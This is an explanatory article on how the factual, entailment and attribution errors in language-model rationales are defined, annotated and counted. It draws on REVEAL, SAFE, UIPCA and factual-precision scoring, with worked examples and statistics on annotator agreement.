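# Factual, entailment and attribution errors in language-model explanations

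## What does it mean to say that a model's explanation is hallucinated?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a question and give reasons for its answer, and people often use those reasons to decide whether to trust the answer. The reasons can go wrong in three ways: a statement can be false, the conclusion may not follow from the statements before it, or a citation may point to a source that does not exist or does not support the statement beside it. People commonly call all three "hallucination", though researchers first used the word for something much narrower.

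### The parts of an explanation

A rationale, or explanation, is the set of reasons a model writes in support of its answer. A rationale written as a sequence of steps before the answer is called a chain of thought. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of methods for judging such chains, distinguish the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. The query is everything the model receives, including any documents retrieved by a search. The trace is the text between the query and the answer, which evaluators usually split into steps, often at sentence or paragraph breaks.

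A claim is a statement in a rationale that a reader can check separately. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) allows a claim to be anything from a short statement to an entire theorem, depending on the subject. Some claims are given in the query, and the model derives others from them. A claim used to derive a later step is a premise of that step.

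Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Everyday reasoning rarely meets this standard, so language research also uses a looser one, which requires only that a careful reader who accepted the premises would accept the conclusion. In natural language inference, a long-established task, a person or program applies this looser standard to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open.

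You and colleagues treat entailment as a matter of degree. Their entailment model is a function E that takes a sequence of premises P and a hypothesis H and returns a number E(P, H) between 0 and 1, where classical logic would allow only 0 or 1. Suppose the premises are that Sarah put on her running shoes, that she stretched by the sidewalk and that the sun was setting. For the hypothesis that Sarah is going for an evening run, the function might return 0.85. The hypothesis that Sarah lives in Philadelphia does not follow at all, because nothing in the premises bears on where she lives, but it may well be true. Likewise, an "unsupported" claim may be true, since the word means only that the evidence examined does not back the claim.

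### How one word came to cover several failures

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant output detached from the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summarisation then adapted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as containing a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document, however good the summary is otherwise. It distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that is not there.

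One of their news articles reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and names Sadiq Khan as his likely Labour rival. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because the article mentions Khan, but not as a former mayor. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is an extrinsic hallucination because the article gives no year, even though the date is correct.

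Maynez and colleagues had people check summaries of 500 articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information that isn't in the source, were erroneous. Those systems are long obsolete, and the rates don't describe current ones. The correct additions are still relevant because they show that a text can be unfaithful to its source and still true, as when a summary adds a correct date that the article doesn't give. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions where they improved a summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that they can do so.

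Then people began asking models questions without supplying a document. There was no source text to compare the answers with, so "hallucination" increasingly came to mean a false claim, and the word now covered two kinds of error. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factuality (whether the claim is correct) from source faithfulness (whether the supplied evidence supports it).

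Researchers still disagree about whether "hallucination" should mean a departure from fact or a departure from what the model was given. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes reserving the word for the second, and counts the training data as part of what the model was given. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might, in late 2024, name Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Under this definition, the answer is a factual mistake but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. If a model is instead given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where the document places them, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games were held in Paris.

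Liu and colleagues prefer a single definition that everyone can use. The evaluator first chooses a reference world, which can be the real world, a document or even the position on a chessboard, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Every claim in the output is then true, false or unknown relative to that world, and the output counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false. So if a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, whether the answer is hallucinated depends on whether the passage or the real world is the reference. The definition makes evaluation clearer because many disputes about whether something "is a hallucination" are disputes about the reference world, which evaluators are now required to name.

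### Why a bad inference slips through

The claims in a rationale can all be true and match their sources even though the conclusion does not follow from them. Factuality checks and source checks do not detect this error because they test only the claims, not the inference from the claims to the conclusion.

The definition from Liu and colleagues has the same gap, since it also depends on finding a false claim. It leaves the extraction of claims to whoever builds the evaluation, so an evaluator could treat "this follows from that" as one more claim and mark it false. But Liu and colleagues have in mind factual assertions about entities, events and states of the world, and a program that lists those will miss an inference marked by the word "so".

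Other researchers include bad inferences in their taxonomies, but under different categories. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, classify "logical inconsistency" as a kind of unfaithfulness, along with ignoring the user's instructions. Their example is a solution of 2x + 3 = 11 that correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then gives x = 3. This category fits a step that contradicts the one before it, but many bad inferences contradict nothing, because their premises don't determine whether the conclusion is true.

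Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, come closer with "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but rests on flawed reasoning or lacks proper evidence. However, their formal version compares each statement with the training data rather than with the premises in the rationale, so it could not identify the faulty step. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separate knowledge-based from logic-based hallucinations. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "reasoning hallucination" for output that looks logical but contains misapplied logic or unsupported inferences. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) uses "hallucination" differently, for a plausible explanation that misrepresents the computation behind the answer, which is a failure of process faithfulness.

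### Valid arguments and sound ones

Logicians have clearer terms for part of this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Validity therefore concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so an argument from false premises can still be valid.

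The opposite case, an invalid argument made up of true statements, is easier to miss because a reader who already believes the conclusion has little reason to notice the error. The logic course notes *Philosophy 112* give this example: some ducks are birds; no birds are mammals; therefore no ducks are mammals. All three statements are true, but the argument is invalid because the first premise covers only some ducks and leaves open the possibility that others are mammals.

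A faulty chain of algebra from You and colleagues shows both kinds of failure. The problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, but the model miscopies the fraction as 3/5. It then derives 5x = 9x − 20 from the miscopied equation, when the correct result of multiplying out is 5x = 9x − 21, and concludes that x = 5.

The miscopied fraction does not match the one in the problem, and the equation containing 20 does not follow from the line above it. The last step is valid, since 5x = 9x − 20 implies x = 5, but its result is wrong (the correct value is 14) because it relies on the earlier mistakes. Someone who marked every wrong line as a reasoning error would therefore mislabel the last step.

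The same false sentence can be a different kind of error in different contexts. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the query gives the year as 1955, the sentence conflicts with the information supplied. If the earlier steps say that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the sentence is a bad inference from them. Both errors can occur in the same sentence.

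Research on language models does not always use logical terms as logicians do. You et al. call a chain sound when each derived claim follows from the claims before it, and they assume the starting claims are true. Logicians call this property validity.

Even soundness in the full sense leaves out sources. Someone who knows two heights by heart can argue soundly from them without citing anything. A reader who does not know the heights is in a different position and needs some way to check them, which is what a citation is for. An explanation therefore has three relations that can fail:

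- Between a claim and the world. A factual error is a claim that is false of the world it describes, or of the world that the prompt sets up when the task is self-contained, as with the miscopied fraction.
- Between premises and conclusion. An entailment error is a step that does not follow from its premises, whether or not those premises are true.
- Between a claim and its source. An attribution error is a claim with no citation where one is due, or with a citation to a source that does not exist or does not support it.

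### One question, four explanations

The Eiffel Tower, at 330 m, is taller than the Washington Monument, at 169 m. A model asked whether the tower is taller might write any of the four rationales below. One is sound and well cited, and the other three each contain a single error.

| Version | Reasons and citations | Claims true? | Conclusion follows? | Sources support claims? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
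| Sound | The tower is 330 m high and the monument 169 m; each cited page gives the height | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variant 1 | The tower is 330 m high and the monument 269 m; the page cited for the monument wrongly gives 269 m | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variant 2 | The tower dates from 1889 and the monument from 1884; each cited page gives the completion date | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variant 3 | The tower is 330 m high and the monument 169 m; the page cited for the monument gives only opening hours | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

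Variant 1 contains only a factual error. The rationale exactly reproduces a mistake in its source, so checking the citation turns up no problem, and the conclusion follows because 330 is more than 269. In Variant 3, the height is correct but the citation doesn't support it, because the linked page gives the monument's opening times and not its height.

The older pair of questions misses only variant 2. Both dates are correct and both citations are good, but a completion date doesn't determine a height. The heights could be swapped without changing either date.

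A well-informed reader might fill the gap in the argument with the true premise that each structure was the tallest in the world when it was finished, which implies that the later one is taller. But another reader might fill it with the false premise that newer monuments are always taller. The rationale contains neither premise, so the step as written is an entailment error. A labelling protocol has to specify how much annotators may fill in when a rationale leaves out a premise.

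All four rationales reach the correct answer, "yes", so they all get full marks on a test that scores only the answer. The score also depends on luck. If the faulty page in Variant 1 had given 369 m instead of 269 m, the same kind of error would have produced the answer "no". Correct answers with bad reasoning also occur outside invented examples. Lee and Hockenmaier cite results from ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark of step-by-step mathematical solutions, in which the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level problems.

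The type of error determines where to start fixing the explanation. Yu and colleagues give the example of a calculation based on a retrieved value. If the value lacks support, the repair starts with its source, and if the value is right but the arithmetic is wrong, the repair starts with the inference. In the tower example, Variant 1 needs a better page for the monument's height. Looking up the dates again would not fix Variant 2, because they are already correct. Variant 3 needs only a new link.

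## How can an annotator tell which kind of error a step contains?

To choose the right repair, an annotator has to read the rationale and decide what, if anything, is wrong with each step. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) developed a manual procedure for this in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* and used it to build REVEAL, a dataset of model-written answers with human labels on every step.

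### The REVEAL protocol

Each sentence of an answer counts as one step, and annotators make up to four decisions about it, in this order:

1. Relevance. They decide whether the step helps to answer the question. An irrelevant step does not make the reasoning incorrect.
2. Type. A step that brings in knowledge which someone should check against an outside source is an attribution step. A step that only draws an inference from the question or from earlier steps is a logical step. Some steps are both.
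3. Support. For an attribution step, they compare the sentence with a paragraph of evidence and mark it as fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported.
4. Logic. For a logical step, they decide whether it follows from the question and the steps before it.

"Attribution" has a different sense here from the attribution errors defined earlier, which concern a model's citations, because the models in this study cited nothing. Jacovi and colleagues retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs for each attribution step, and annotators read them in turn, stopping if they found full support or a contradiction. An "unsupported" label therefore means only that annotators found neither support nor a contradiction in those paragraphs. The "contradicted" label is the closest to a factual error.

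To separate factual errors from logical ones, annotators assume that every outside fact in the answer is true when they judge its logic, and that every inference is correct when they judge its facts. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether California or Texas has the bigger population. In the answer, Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, so Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is correct because 39.53 is more than 39.24. An annotator who knew that California has more people, and didn't assume the figures were true, might mark the inference wrong as well and so count one wrong number as two errors.

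By convention, if a logical step is incorrect, the logic of later logical steps is undefined, so the annotator gives them no verdict. A false fact does not prevent the annotator from judging the logic of later steps, as the Texas example shows.

Jacovi and colleagues had annotators check facts and logic as separate tasks, often with different people doing each. Checking a fact means reading one paragraph closely with no other context, while checking logic means keeping the whole answer in mind and noticing what is missing. They found that these two ways of thinking can interfere with each other. For each task, they collected five sets of labels per answer from a pool of 13 annotators, each with a written justification. Annotating a step took five to ten minutes, which helps explain why such datasets are rare.

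To identify entailment errors, annotators were asked whether an inference is "consistent with the previous steps". This is a weaker test than the protocol's definition, which counts a logical step as correct if a reader can infer it from the earlier steps. In the Eiffel Tower example, the conclusion that the tower is taller is consistent with the two completion dates but does not follow from them. The answer options use the phrase "correct inference", which suggests the stricter test, but an annotator could reasonably have read the question either way.

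### What the labels showed

The answers came from GPT-3, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2, which are several generations old, so the error rates are out of date. The questions came from four existing sets and included yes-or-no questions that needed background knowledge, questions that required linking two facts, questions about whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and estimation problems, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

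The main part of REVEAL has 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps. In 77.3% of the answers, at least one step was not fully supported by the evidence, and in 18.5% at least one step was illogical. Only 200 answers passed on every step. The pattern was the same for individual steps. Annotators found full support for 43.8% of the attribution steps, and 87.5% of the logical steps were correct.

These models did worse on attribution than on logic, but the gap overstates how often they got facts wrong. "Not fully supported" includes partially supported claims and claims for which the search found nothing useful. The estimation problems added to this overstatement because they were designed around numbers that are hard to look up.

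Jacovi and colleagues checked how much this mattered by examining 40 unsupported steps, ten from each set of questions. They judged 19 false and 21 true. For 13 of the true steps, the retrieved paragraphs were relevant, but the annotator needed to know something else, such as that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery. For another six, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. One step made two claims, only one of which had support. The last referred to the basketball player Jaylen Brown only as "Brown", which misdirected the search.

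Even the figure of 19 may be too high. According to the notes on individual steps, the researchers counted some as "not factual" because they could find no evidence for them. One was the statement that a man named Jayantha Ketagoda is married to a woman named Jaya, which could be true even though the researchers found no evidence of it.

This is why REVEAL labels support rather than truth. An annotator given a paragraph can usually tell whether it supports a sentence, but often can't tell whether the sentence is true. Reading "unsupported" as "false" would have meant misjudging about half of the 40 steps, though with a sample this small the true share could be anywhere from a little over a third to about two-thirds. Yu and colleagues, whose 2026 survey supplies another labelling scheme, count missing support as a failure in itself if the task requires the answer to rest on a supplied document.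 If the claim is about the world at large, they treat it as unknown after a failed search.

### How well did programs reproduce the labels?

Jacovi and colleagues then tested six verifiers, programs that judge whether a step is correct. Four were general language models given a few examples. The other two were FacTool, a fact-checking system built on GPT-3, and a smaller T5 model trained specifically on natural language inference.

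They scored the verifiers by macro-F1. The F1 for a label combines the share of the verifier's uses of that label that were right with the share of steps deserving the label that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. This matters for logic because about 80% of the logical steps in the test were correct. A verifier that approved everything would be right about 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44 out of 100.

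| Verifier | Support (yes or no) | Support, contradiction or neither | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| FacTool | 71.1 | not tested | not tested |
| T5 inference model | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |

All five verifiers tested on both tasks did worse on logic than on the yes-or-no question about support. The T5 model scored highest on support and lowest on logic, where it barely beat the score for approving everything. The general models mostly erred by approving incorrect inferences. GPT-3, for instance, had an F1 of 86.7 on correct inferences and 32.2 on incorrect ones.

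Jacovi and colleagues conclude that models that write reasoning struggle more with attribution, while models that check it (verifiers) struggle more with logic. The finding about verifiers depends on how support is tested. When verifiers also had to distinguish contradiction from lack of evidence, four of the five scored lower on support than on logic. Only about 6% of the cases were contradictions, so that result rests on few examples.

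Judging each step separately also improved verdicts on whether the whole answer was sound. PaLM 2's macro-F1 was 61.9 when it judged the whole answer at once and 76.4 when the researchers combined its verdicts on the separate steps. GPT-3's score rose from 35.6 to 71.9.

### One label per step, or several?

Two schemes from 2026 differ on whether a step should get more than one label. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained a verifier that checks each step while another model is still writing the answer. The writing model must link facts from several supplied passages to answer each question, and it may do only one thing per step: take a fact from a passage, make an inference from earlier steps, or give the final answer.

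The SAFE verifier goes through its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. For an ordinary step, it begins with usefulness:

- Overthinking: the earlier steps already settle the answer.
- Off-topic: the step concerns something the question does not need.
- Redundancy: the step repeats an earlier one.
- Inefficiency: the step announces a plan or does nothing.

The verifier checks a step for truth or logic only if it passes all of these checks. If the step takes a fact from a passage, the verifier looks for a contradiction with the passage, a claim that isn't in the passage, a mistaken report that information is missing, and a fact introduced before the link that makes it relevant. If the step is an inference, the verifier checks only whether any calculation, comparison or deduction is valid.

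A step that is both redundant and false therefore counts only as redundant. Kwon and colleagues report that 64.1% of the errors their verifier detected were the procedural errors listed above, and they suggest that many failures come from badly structured reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The figure is weak evidence for this because the procedural checks come first, so every off-topic falsehood adds to the procedural total. In REVEAL, an irrelevant step isn't an error at all, so the two schemes could give very different error rates for the same text.

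The categories seem useful for correcting answers. Across five fairly small models, average accuracy was 76.7% with no checking, 75.2% when the models checked their own steps, and 85.6% with the SAFE verifier. Leaving any one of the three main categories out of the verifier's training lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the category. But telling the writing model what to do next helped more than telling it what was wrong. With Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 85.5% with guidance alone and 81.9% with a diagnosis alone.

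These results concern final answers and don't establish that the labels are right. A language model created most of the verifier's examples of errors by planting known mistakes in correct chains. Planted mistakes are likely to fit their categories more neatly than natural ones.

Yu and colleagues use a record with five separate fields, which they call UIPCA after the initials:

- U, for an unsupported premise.
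- I, for an invalid inference.
- P, for propagation, where a later step depends on an error already confirmed.
- C, for consistency, where the final answer contradicts the visible reasoning.
- A, for action, where releasing the answer breaks a policy fixed in advance.

An annotator enters 1 if the check confirms a failure, 0 if it rules one out, and a third value if the evidence is inconclusive. A hidden step therefore gets the third value rather than 0.

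Yu and colleagues work through two wrong answers from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In Case A, the model must find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. A standard shortcut is to find the remainder for each number and multiply those. Since 1024 is 31 × 33 + 1, its remainder is 1, but the model writes 29. It also gets the other three remainders wrong, multiplies all four and answers 27, when the correct answer is 3. Yu and colleagues record an invalid inference and its reuse, but no inconsistency, because the answer agrees with the faulty working.

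Case B concerns which of three statements are enough to identify a number. Steps 2 to 7 correctly show that statement I, combined with either II or III, gives 43. Step 8 then wrongly claims that II and III are enough without I. Both establish only that the first digit is one more than the second, which is also true of 32 and 54. This is an invalid inference, but it does not propagate because no later step uses it. The model then picks an answer option that conflicts with its earlier correct results, which is a separate failure of consistency.

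A test that scored only the answers would mark both cases wrong. The record shows that Case A needs new remainders and a new multiplication, while in Case B most of the working can stand and the model has to match its results to the options again. An annotator can see only as much of the record as the model's provider discloses. Given only the final answer to Case A, an annotator can redo the sum and find that 27 is wrong, but can't tell which step failed.

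Neither case contains a premise error. Yu and colleagues give an example from puzzles in which a model must colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour. Some models invent connections and then reason correctly from the wrong graph. Teaching such a model the rules of colouring would not help, because the error is in the graph it starts from.

### Borderline cases

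Annotators most often have trouble with arithmetic. A wrong sum looks like a factual error because it is false, but it also does not follow from the numbers. REVEAL, SAFE and UIPCA all treat a calculation from earlier steps as a matter of logic, which matches how an error in it is repaired. If the model recalls a wrong number from memory, the error is factual. In one REVEAL example, a model estimates the volume of blood in a newborn baby by dividing a mass of 25 grams by a density of 0.994 grams per cubic centimetre. The division is right, but the first step gives the wrong mass.

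Unstated premises are harder, because nearly every everyday argument has some. Jacovi and colleagues give two examples that look alike on paper:

- A black widow is a spider and peaches are a fruit, so a black widow would have a use for peaches. This counts as a logical error.
- Taco Bell has thousands of restaurants and Roy Rogers has fewer than 500, so more people go in and out of Taco Bell each year. This counts as correct.

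The argument about restaurants also relies on an unstated premise, that a typical Roy Rogers doesn't draw many times more customers than a typical Taco Bell. Most readers would assume this without noticing, whereas no one would assume whatever is supposed to connect spiders with peaches. The annotators are applying the looser standard of entailment, so the label depends on which unstated premises the reader will accept.

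The SAFE verifier is stricter. In one test question, the model had to say which of two films had the director who died earlier. It began with Chester Withey's date of death. The date was in the passages, but the verifier rejected the step because no earlier step had established that Withey directed either film, and it told the model to state that first. When the same model checked its own work, it accepted the step and eventually answered with the director's name instead of the film's. A rule this strict leaves annotators less to disagree about, but it also rejects steps that most readers would follow easily.

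A skipped step can also be a sign that a chain of thought does not reflect how the model reached its answer. When Shen and colleagues had annotators look for such signs, skipped steps were the most common, at 24.36%. That is a judgement about process faithfulness. The same skipped step may be a harmless gap in an otherwise valid argument, so an annotator should not mark an entailment error just because the step's absence suggests unfaithfulness.

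A misread prompt counts here as a factual error, like the miscopied fraction in the algebra example from You and colleagues, but it is easy to mistake for bad reasoning. REVEAL has no category for it, so an annotator could treat a misquoted number as a bad inference from the question. The annotator could also treat it as a new fact and search Wikipedia for it, which would be pointless because the number exists only in the problem.

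Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, avoid this by sorting statements before checking them. They use one language model to audit another's reasoning. The auditing model first classifies each statement as restating something from the question, drawing an inference, stating a general rule or only organising the text. It then checks the statement against the question and the earlier reasoning. To record a misreading, it must cite both what the reasoning claims the question states and what the question does state. The same requirement would help human annotators, because they would have to reread the question before attributing an error to the inference.

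The same mistake can occur with a supplied document. In another SAFE example, a model places Lake Eden in New York, citing a passage about a different place called Eden. Another passage places the lake in Alberta, Canada. The verifier labels the step as contradictory rather than as faulty logic.

The schemes differ most over steps that reuse an earlier error. In the same algebra example, the last step correctly solves an incorrect equation from an earlier step. The logic of the last step is undefined under the REVEAL convention, whereas UIPCA classifies the step as a valid inference that propagates an error. The UIPCA label gives more information, but it requires the annotator to show that the step depends on the error, and neither two wrong steps in a row nor a repeated mistake is enough to show this.

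The REVEAL convention is simpler but misses some errors. In Case A, the model finds each of the four remainders directly from the question, so the wrong ones after the first error are separate mistakes. If each remainder had its own step, an annotator following REVEAL would mark the first wrong step as incorrect and give no verdict on the later ones.

A single sentence can also contain two errors. One of the 40 steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined reads "There are 1000 * 100 = 10000 pennies in 1 US dollar." The product is 100,000, and a dollar contains 100 pennies. The researchers noted only "wrong math", but correcting the multiplication would still leave the sentence false. In REVEAL, annotators can assign such a step the "both" type and judge its facts and logic separately, but they used that type for only about 1% of steps. A verifier that stops at the first error would miss the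 other until the next round.

Splitting the sentence into single claims before labelling removes most of the difficulty, and Gai and colleagues do this routinely. However, the results depend on how finely the annotator splits the text. Yu and colleagues point out that merging a correct operation with a faulty one makes the location of the first error less precise, and that treating every step as dependent on its neighbour can make an isolated mistake look like propagation. Both choices change the numbers even though the model's text is the same.

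### How far do annotators agree?

Two people can follow the same instructions and still label a step differently. A plain percentage of agreement is a poor measure of this, because people will often agree by luck when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when there are two annotators. If p is the share of items on which they agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

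kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Suppose two annotators label 100 steps, each marks ten as wrong, and they agree on 90 steps. If each had picked ten steps at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

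alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is also 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance, but it can handle any number of annotators, even when different people label different items. That suits REVEAL, where each answer had five annotators from a larger pool. Jacovi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logical steps, so their annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have by labeling at random.

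For UIPCA, two members of a laboratory independently labelled 48 cases containing 334 steps. Before they discussed their differences, kappa was 0.653 for unsupported premises, 0.730 for invalid inferences and 0.858 for propagation. They agreed on where the first error was in 41 of the 48 cases, and on its type in all but one of those. These counts include cases where both found no error. They agreed perfectly on consistency, but only four cases had an inconsistency.

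The figures don't show whether the newer scheme is more reliable, because kappa and alpha are different statistics and the annotators did different tasks. REVEAL annotators chose among four degrees of support, using paragraphs that a search had returned, while the UIPCA annotators recorded whether particular failures were present. Five people drawn from a pool also have more room to disagree than two colleagues. The texts differed too, and both statistics depend on how common each label is in the texts. Yu and colleagues add that their annotators worked with steps already marked out, and that the figures do not test whether the assumed links between steps were right. This matters especially for the high propagation figure, which depends on those links. A fair comparison would need the same people to apply both schemes to the same answers.

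REVEAL set aside every answer with a step on which fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label. This removed 18% of the answers, so the error rates for the main set leave out the hardest cases. To learn why annotators disagreed, the researchers read the justifications for the disputed steps and sorted the causes, allowing more than one per step.

General knowledge was the most common cause of disagreement in the 199 disputed attribution steps, at 25.63%. For example, some annotators would accept that an animal with prey is a predator, while others wanted this stated in the evidence. The second most common cause, at 23.62%, was the boundary between partial support and no support. Other disputes involved rounded numbers, vague references and tense. "Westworld was directed by Jonathan Nolan" might refer to the film or to the television series, whose pilot Nolan directed. "Maradona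 is a soccer player" is in the present tense, but the evidence describes a former player.

Among the 52 disputed logical steps, the disagreement involved calculations or units in 42.31%, unclear references in 30.77%, and an invalid inference in an earlier step in 28.85%. The rule about steps after a bad inference seems to have been difficult to follow, since an annotator has to notice the first bad inference before applying the rule. Better instructions could settle some disputes, such as those about when to use general knowledge, and a calculator or formal solver could settle others. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest recruiting annotators who know the subject.

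Annotators agree more after discussing their labels, so an agreement figure depends on when it was measured. Shen and colleagues report kappas between 0.81 and 0.97 for their labels of faithful and unfaithful reasoning. They measured agreement after the two annotators had discussed their disagreements and checked each other's labels, and after the researchers had discarded the unresolved cases. The kappas therefore measure how settled the final labels are, not how often two people working alone would agree.

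Agreement percentages for automatic auditors need similar care. Gai and colleagues ran their audit with two different models on a set of commonsense questions, and the models agreed on whether there was any flaw in 83.8% of the answers. If each model had flagged a fifth of the answers at random, they would have agreed on 68%, and on that assumption 83.8% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. This comparison covers only whether an answer contains a flaw, so even two auditors that always agreed on that could put the flaw in different categories.

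## How are false statements in an explanation counted?

Human labelling is too slow for routine testing, so most factuality scores now come from programs. Nearly all of these follow the same procedure:

1. Split the text into claims. A sentence saying that Ronaldo won two trophies, the Campeonato Paulista and the Copa do Brasil, while playing for Corinthians contains three.
2. Make each claim readable alone, so that "he won the Copa do Brasil" names Ronaldo. Many programs also discard opinions, advice and anything else that no source could settle.
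3. Find evidence, usually through a web search or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
4. Give a verdict: the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.
5. Divide the number of claims that hold by the total. This share is called factual precision.

FActScore established the approach in 2023, using biographies written by ChatGPT. SAFE followed in 2024 and used Google searches as evidence. It is unrelated to the verifier of the same name from Kwon and colleagues. VeriScore, also from 2024, kept only checkable claims, with their dates and places attached. Researchers still use all three as baselines.

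Precision doesn't measure what a text leaves out, so a model can score 100% by stating one safe fact. SAFE also measures recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. K is the number of true claims a full answer should contain, and a drawback of the method is that the evaluator has to choose it. If P is precision and R is recall, the combined score is 2PR / (P + R). With K set at 20, an answer that makes five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a combined score of 0.4.

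Precision also gives every claim the same weight. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) argues for weighting claims by importance. Such weighting matters a great deal for rationales, where the conclusion may depend on one premise while the other claims are background.

### How the counting rules move the score

Suppose a rationale yields ten claims, and the evidence supports six, contradicts one and leaves three undecided. The contradicted claim could be an example from *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), which says that as of 2026, France has 64.5 million people, not counting its overseas departments. Suppose the model got only the year wrong. One program might count the whole sentence as one false claim, while another might split it into the population figure, the year and the exclusion, and count two true claims and one false one.

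| Undecided claims | Sentence kept whole | Sentence split into three |
|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 6 of 10 = 60% | 8 of 12 = 67% |
| Are dropped | 6 of 7 = 86% | 8 of 9 = 89% |
| Count as true | 9 of 10 = 90% | 11 of 12 = 92% |

The same text, checked against the same evidence, can score anything from 60% to 92%.

Recent work uses all three rules. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) groups undecided claims with contradicted ones when comparing checkers, and *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) does the same for its main results. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), raters mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and ambiguous claims count as true. A study of reasoning traces described below drops undecided cases. *Nomad* (2026) gives partial credit, scoring a claim 0.25 if its cited source could not be retrieved. Giving the three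 undecided claims above the same partial credit would yield 67.5% with the sentence kept whole.

None of these rules is right for every purpose. Counting undecided claims as false penalises true statements that are hard to look up, and the REVEAL annotations showed that such statements are common. But if undecided claims count as true, a model is rewarded for inventing things too obscure to check. A reader can allow for either bias only if the evaluator reports the three verdicts separately, rather than just a final percentage.

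A checker can also return an undecided verdict when the evidence is sufficient. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly small open model on 293 claims that people had labelled. In one condition, they gave it small collections of evidence in which the right passage was easy to find. The simplest version of the checker answered "not enough information" for 34 decidable claims, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide 15 of those 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but automatic rules meant to catch unreliable verdicts overturned it.

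One of the claims was that Labor Day cannot honour what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence that contradicts this, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the rules changed the verdict to "not enough information". More searching would not have helped here, but search does matter when evidence is hard to find. With the full source collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

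### What goes wrong in the splitting

Programs differ widely in how finely they split a response into claims. When Wang and colleagues ran several on the same 380 responses, averaging 465 words each, SAFE checked about 94 claims per response, VeriScore 34 and the newer FastFact 17. One false claim among 17 lowers precision by about 6 percentage points, while one among 94 lowers it by about 1. Scores from different programs are therefore not comparable, even when both are called factual precision.

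Fine splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. "France has a population of 64.5 million" is true only if the figure excludes the overseas departments, so a checker that finds a total including them could mark it false. Keeping the sentence whole avoids this, but then one wrong detail makes the entire sentence count as false. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger instead store a core statement with its qualifiers attached. The checker receives them together and marks the part that is wrong, and the score counts each part separately. The method also removes duplicates. Without that step, the sentence about Ronaldo would produce four units, because "played for Corinthians" would be attached to each of the two trophies.

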